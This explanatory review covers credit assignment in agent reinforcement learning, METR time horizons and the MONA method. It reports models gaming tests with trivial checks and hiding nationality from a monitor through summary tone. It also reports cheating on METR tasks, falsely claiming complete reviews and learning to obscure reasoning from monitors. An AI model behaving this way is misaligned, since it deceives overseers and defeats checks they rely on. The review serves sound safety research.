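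They compared four rewards. The strictest gave points only for a plan that met every constraint. A milestone reward added points for meeting all the common-sense rules or all the traveller's requirements, and a detailed reward added further points for the share of individual checks passed. A staged reward began with the detailed version and later switched to pass or fail. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test tasks.

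| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Pass or fail | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Milestone | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Detailed | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient, since the pass-or-fail reward never came first, and that the smaller models struggle with credit assignment. These numbers only weakly support either claim. The pass-or-fail reward came second with two of the three models and was never more than 3.3 points behind the best. With 1,000 test tasks, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. All four rewards also give one score to the whole attempt, so they differ in how much information the score contains, not in how the trainer divides it among the steps.

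Model size affected success far more than the choice of reward did. With every reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was at least 22 percentage points higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

The mix of tasks also mattered. Training the 3-billion-parameter model only on the hardest tasks gave 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to successes on the hardest tasks being too rare to learn from, which is an exploration problem. Pu and colleagues found that removing the hardest tasks also hurt performance. The two results are compatible if hard tasks help only once the model sometimes solves them.

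Methods designed to improve exploration helped only the smallest model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.1% to 36.9% with DAPO and to 37.5% with ARPO, which starts extra branches where the model is uncertain. With the 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored 62.8%, while DAPO and ARPO each scored about 58%.

Wu and colleagues also made tools fail at random during training and then tested the 3-billion-parameter model without failures. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but a 10% rate clearly lowered the model's success rate. If an attempt makes nine tool calls, a 10% failure rate disrupts about six attempts in ten. Wu and colleagues think this left the model with too few successes to learn from. Good decisions also get blamed for random failures, so noisier credit assignment could have contributed to the drop.

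These results suggest that a capable base model, suitable tasks and a reliable environment matter more than how detailed the final score is. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because the successful attempts used for fine-tuning averaged only 9.2 tool calls.

### Other recipes for long attempts

Several other teams published training methods for long tasks in the autumn of 2026. The four below don't try to measure what each turn contributed. *Marathoner* (2026) is the closest to standard GRPO. Its reward combines a pass-or-fail result with a bonus for useful work late in the attempt, to teach the agent to keep making progress.

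*Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that use text and images to research questions, found that training on longer attempts was not enough. Early in training, the model was still weak and spent its extra turns on unproductive exploration. The remedy was to train the model on a teacher's feedback first, then gradually raise the number of turns, and intervene if the model stopped exploring too early.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) identifies context limits as the main difficulty for search agents. An agent may run out of space before it answers, so the attempt ends without useful feedback, and old search results can distract it from its current task. The training method allows a longer history but keeps only recent tool outputs in full. It also gives a small bonus for tool calls, but only if the answer received some reward. Without that condition, an agent could collect the bonus by searching without ever answering,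 much as Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent learned to keep working instead of finishing.

*Traverse* (2026) more directly identifies credit assignment as a problem. Early searches often include irrelevant results and abandoned ideas, so the final reward doesn't clearly show whether those searches were useful. The agent divides a long search into segments by saving its findings to memory, and the trainer updates the model only on the last segment. This removes the noise from earlier segments, but it also means training doesn't reinforce useful searches in them, such as one that found the decisive document.

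Some developers still use critics. Pu and colleagues note that PPO-style training remains in use for large agent models, and cite GLM-4.5, an open model. A team may keep trajectory-level credit because it is simple and works well enough, so its popularity is only weak evidence that finer credit wouldn't help.

### How long the tasks are that models now complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of task length. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

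METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

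OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October they completed on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depends greatly on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

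Time horizons have wide margins of error. METR (2026) expanded its earlier set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

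Cheating can affect the results even more. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

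A time horizon also differs from the horizon in credit assignment, which is the number of actions before the outcome. METR points out that agents are often much faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A model may write in one step a program that would take a person an afternoon, so the credit is divided among few turns. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

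Models still do worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The article adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In such work, the lack of reliable rewards may limit performance before credit assignment does.

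### Small errors over many steps

Compounding error is another possible reason for failure on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 90% chance of success |
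|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small improvements in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially while progress on single steps appears to slow.

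Sinha and colleagues then measured how reliability changes over a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so only the number of turns changed.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, a 32-billion-parameter model, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, its average reliability per turn was at most about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, even though the sum was no harder at turn 15 than at turn 1.

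The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long context did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

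Models with over 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of long context over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did overcome it, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for success rather than a plausible continuation. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. If the first explanation is right, training on final results reduced a problem that could easily be mistaken for poor credit assignment.

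Random slips can't explain most failures on METR's tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six of METR's runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, only about 3% of tasks, rather than two-thirds, would give the same result all six times. Failures therefore depended heavily on the particular task. Some tasks may need more actions than others that take a person the same time, but a missing skill is at least as likely a cause.

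### Why success rates can't settle the question

Scores on long tasks can rise even when credit assignment is poor. Trajectory-level credit is right on average, so training with enough attempts will make progress however noisy the credit for each one is. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to credit. Pu and colleagues raised their trained model's score on the challenge set by 11.5 points just by allowing more turns and tokens during the test. Better pretraining or practice on short tasks can also make single steps more reliable. If reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, a model can complete tasks ten times as long, even if it has learned nothing from long attempts.

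Failure is just as ambiguous, because several faults cause the same drop in performance as tasks get longer. The table lists a test for each.

| Possible cause of failure | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noisy credit during training | More accurate credit raises the score with the same number of attempts |
| Too few successes during training | Nearly every attempt at the hard tasks fails |
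| Random slips | The model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, and goes wrong in different places |
| Self-conditioning | Correcting the errors in the model's history restores its accuracy |
| Lost or cluttered context | Repeating the relevant fact just before the decision restores accuracy |
| A missing skill | The model fails the hard step even when it starts right before it |

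Only the first row is about credit assignment, though poor credit assignment during training could also explain a missing skill. *Choosing Before Acting* finds that success falls as tool calls increase, which is consistent with every row. The paper attributes the decline to errors accumulating over the attempt. Its method trains a separate model to compare possible tool calls before the agent makes one, which could improve the agent's choices regardless of why they were unreliable.

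### Separating length from difficulty

A decisive experiment would make attempts longer without making the task harder. For example, every task could contain four decisions that affect the result. An attempt would take 10 turns in the short version and 100 in the long version, and the extra 90 would be routine commands that the model already carries out reliably. Before training, the researchers would check that the model succeeds equally often on both versions. If it succeeded less often on the long version, they would have to simplify the extra turns or repeat important facts, so that the longer context and random slips didn't affect the comparison.

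They would then train the model on each version in two ways, with the same number of attempts:

- In one run, every turn receives the credit from the final reward.
- In the other, only the four decisive turns receive it. The routine turns stay in the model's input but don't contribute to the update.

If the two runs did equally well on short attempts but the first fell behind on long ones, the cause would be noise from the routine turns, since the tasks, rewards and context would be the same. A third run could give each decision its own credit, measured by restarting the environment, to show how much performance could still improve. Moving the decisions earlier or later would test the effect of delay. Delay alone shouldn't affect undiscounted trajectory-level credit, which is the same at every distance from the reward, but it could affect a critic that passes information back one turn at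 a time.

Existing experiments each have part of this design. Sinha and colleagues varied length while keeping each step equally hard, but they only tested models that were already trained. Pernot and Retault controlled the share of decisive turns exactly, but only in an artificial environment. Foster and colleagues varied the length of the training tasks, but their models learned by imitating an expert rather than from rewards. Zhao and colleagues compared different kinds of credit on video-editing tasks of different lengths, but the longest tasks also differed in content and scoring.

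Adding routine turns to a task would isolate the effect of length but make the task less realistic. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The extra turns in such a task require new decisions that depend on earlier ones, so difficulty increases with length.

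## What long-range credit teaches a model to pursue

How far back credit reaches affects what a model learns to pursue, as well as how quickly it learns. When a final reward strengthens an action from 40 turns earlier, training can teach an agent to read the documentation before writing code. It can also teach an agent to prepare a cheat, so an agent that writes its own tests may learn to write weak ones that its later program will pass easily.

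In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, where at least two of the steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Flattering a user in one reply, by contrast, is single-step reward hacking. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if nobody noticed.

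### Stopping credit at each turn

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits turn $i$ with its own reward and all the later ones, while MONA uses only two terms:

$$\Psi_i^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \Psi_i^{\text{MONA}} = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $r_i^I$ is any immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must judge the action without seeing its results. In practice, the trainer splits each attempt into one-turn attempts, adds the approval and runs the usual policy gradient.

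Suppose an agent writes tests in its first turn and a program in its second. A reviewer scores the tests for correctness only, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The table uses made-up scores and no discounting.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Average score for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
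| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests by 0.4. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them, even though the reviewer can't tell them from thorough tests. A reviewer who also valued coverage would steer the agent towards the thorough ones.

A low discount factor doesn't have the same effect as MONA. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the trivial tests still have an advantage of 0.04, and no other reward counts against them. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes that advantage, but it also removes any reward for useful preparation, which is why MONA adds the approval. A longer-horizon version of MONA counts rewards over the next few steps and excludes all later ones.

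More accurate credit assignment does not protect against multi-step hacks. Trivial tests raise the expected score, so an exact critic would give them positive credit, as would a method like PROVER, which restarts the attempt before and after a passage. Either might teach the hack sooner than GRPO would.

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent learns the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The overseer therefore has to supply roughly what a critic would otherwise learn from results.

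### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards in each comparison on language models, so the two methods differed only in how far back they assigned credit. In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then a program to solve it. The prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored coverage.

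After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests not used in training. A penalty for long programs probably encouraged the other model's hack.

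The second task tested concealment. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

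The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while rarely triggering the monitor. It hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA stayed about the same. The model hid the nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the penalty doesn't explain the concealment.

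The third task, Camera Dropbox, was longer but much simpler. An agent on a 4×4 grid pushes boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. Longer optimisation horizons made this hack more common. Farquhar and colleagues also started one set of runs from a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the behaviour, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

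MONA could safely use a longer horizon when blocking the camera took more boxes. The safe horizon depends on how many steps the reward hack takes, which developers usually won't know in advance.

Long-range credit doesn't always produce such plans. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried this but went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The team suspects a problem with the training set-up. Its evidence on language models comes from attempts of only two steps, far shorter than the tasks agents now perform.

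### When the overseer can't judge a step

A model trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Under MONA, a human overseer would probably have discouraged it. That would have been a pure loss, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, however, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still detect and fix.

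Approval that depends on outcomes can be gamed, even though checking outcomes is an obvious way to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of approval in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen model and using the score of its decision as the approval. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of the summary, so the summaries again carried hidden information about nationality. Approval based on sampled continuations, as in VinePPO, would have the same weakness.

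Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from an imperfect learned overseer. Heath first re-examined the original PPO data, in which agents hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA and perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best run never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

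That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, or that it would stay this weak with more training.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent may also complete a multi-step hack by luck, if the first step looks good for other reasons. And because credit still reaches every token within a turn, a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens before it acts could learn a plan that MONA doesn't interrupt.

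### Behaviour that comes along with success

According to *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, trajectory-level credit is still "the workhorse" for training agents. It can also strengthen actions that did nothing to earn the reward. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and then falsely reports that it ran the full test suite. If the only reward is for the fix, the update makes the false report more likely too.

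Like the redundant search in the program repair, a false report that doesn't affect the score isn't reinforced on average. It can still become more common by chance, and if it does, the reward won't make the model more honest again.

Exact credit wouldn't lower the model's rate of false reports either, because the advantage of the false report is zero. It would stop the random drift but leave the rate at its original level. To lower the rate, the trainer needs a reward based on checking the report.

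There is little direct experimental evidence for this effect, but several studies show that faulty or unnecessary reasoning survives training on final answers. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct solutions that various models wrote before reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, flawed solutions persisted throughout training, though early on they also helped the model reach right answers before it could fully justify them.

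Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that training Qwen2.5 models on final answers raised accuracy without reliably making the answers depend more on the reasoning. Adding a reward for that dependence corrected this without lowering accuracy. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model trained to make biased loan decisions. The model gave the rewarded answer 99.5% of the time after reasoning, and 73.6% or 81.3% of the time, depending on the prompt, when it had to answer at once. Much of its reasoning was unnecessary, although the drop may mean that some of it helped.

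These results don't compare trajectory-level credit with more accurate credit, so they can't show that uniform credit kept the useless steps alive.

False reports are common in finished agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files across 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The experiment didn't examine how the models were trained, and a grader that rewarded confident reports could have taught the same habit directly.

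Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied that direct route in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model could call a program correct and earn $b$ without any check, or call it buggy and earn $r$ if it supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, honestly reporting a buggy program earns more on average than bluffing that it is correct only when $pr > b$. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time, but runs that started well below it usually did. The bluff itself earns the reward, so accurate credit assignment would teach it too.

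A case from a commercial model shows how the two routes can combine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward was at fault because it favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. But the habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy prompt, and many instances of it appeared in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy every word of an example.

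### Supervising steps or outcomes

The safety argument for supervising steps starts from the fact that an unsound method can get the same final score as a sound one. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scored a model's reasoning against a rubric, and unjustified leaps to the answer fell from 175 cases to 50, though one less serious type of flaw rose from 67 to 118.

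Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches is a poor way to stop a model from hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which such penalties led models to hack at a high rate in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

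One advantage of supervising outcomes is that results can be harder to fake than appearances. Hidden tests measure whether a program works, while someone judging a single step has to guess whether that step will help. Rewards for final answers also taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to check its own work, though nobody had specified that step.

Models can also game step-level judges. The model trained with PURE did this by replying "Thank you". *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward helped when optimisation was light. With more optimisation, a model can learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor.

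*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the monitor sees only the final output. One cause is long-range credit. Safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning.

An agent trained with MONA can still fool the judge about its current action, but it gains nothing from preparing to fool the judge later. Ordinary process rewards don't remove the incentive to prepare. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same step scores as MONA still learned to hack. Scoring each step protects against multi-step hacks only if actions get no credit for the scores of later steps.

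Whether to cut off long-range credit depends on which is more reliable, the final result or a person's judgement of each step. For a program with hidden tests that the agent can't influence, cutting off credit discards useful information. It makes more sense when the agent helps produce the evidence used to judge it and a person can tell whether each step is reasonable. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. A highly capable agent may be able to do such harm even in a short step.
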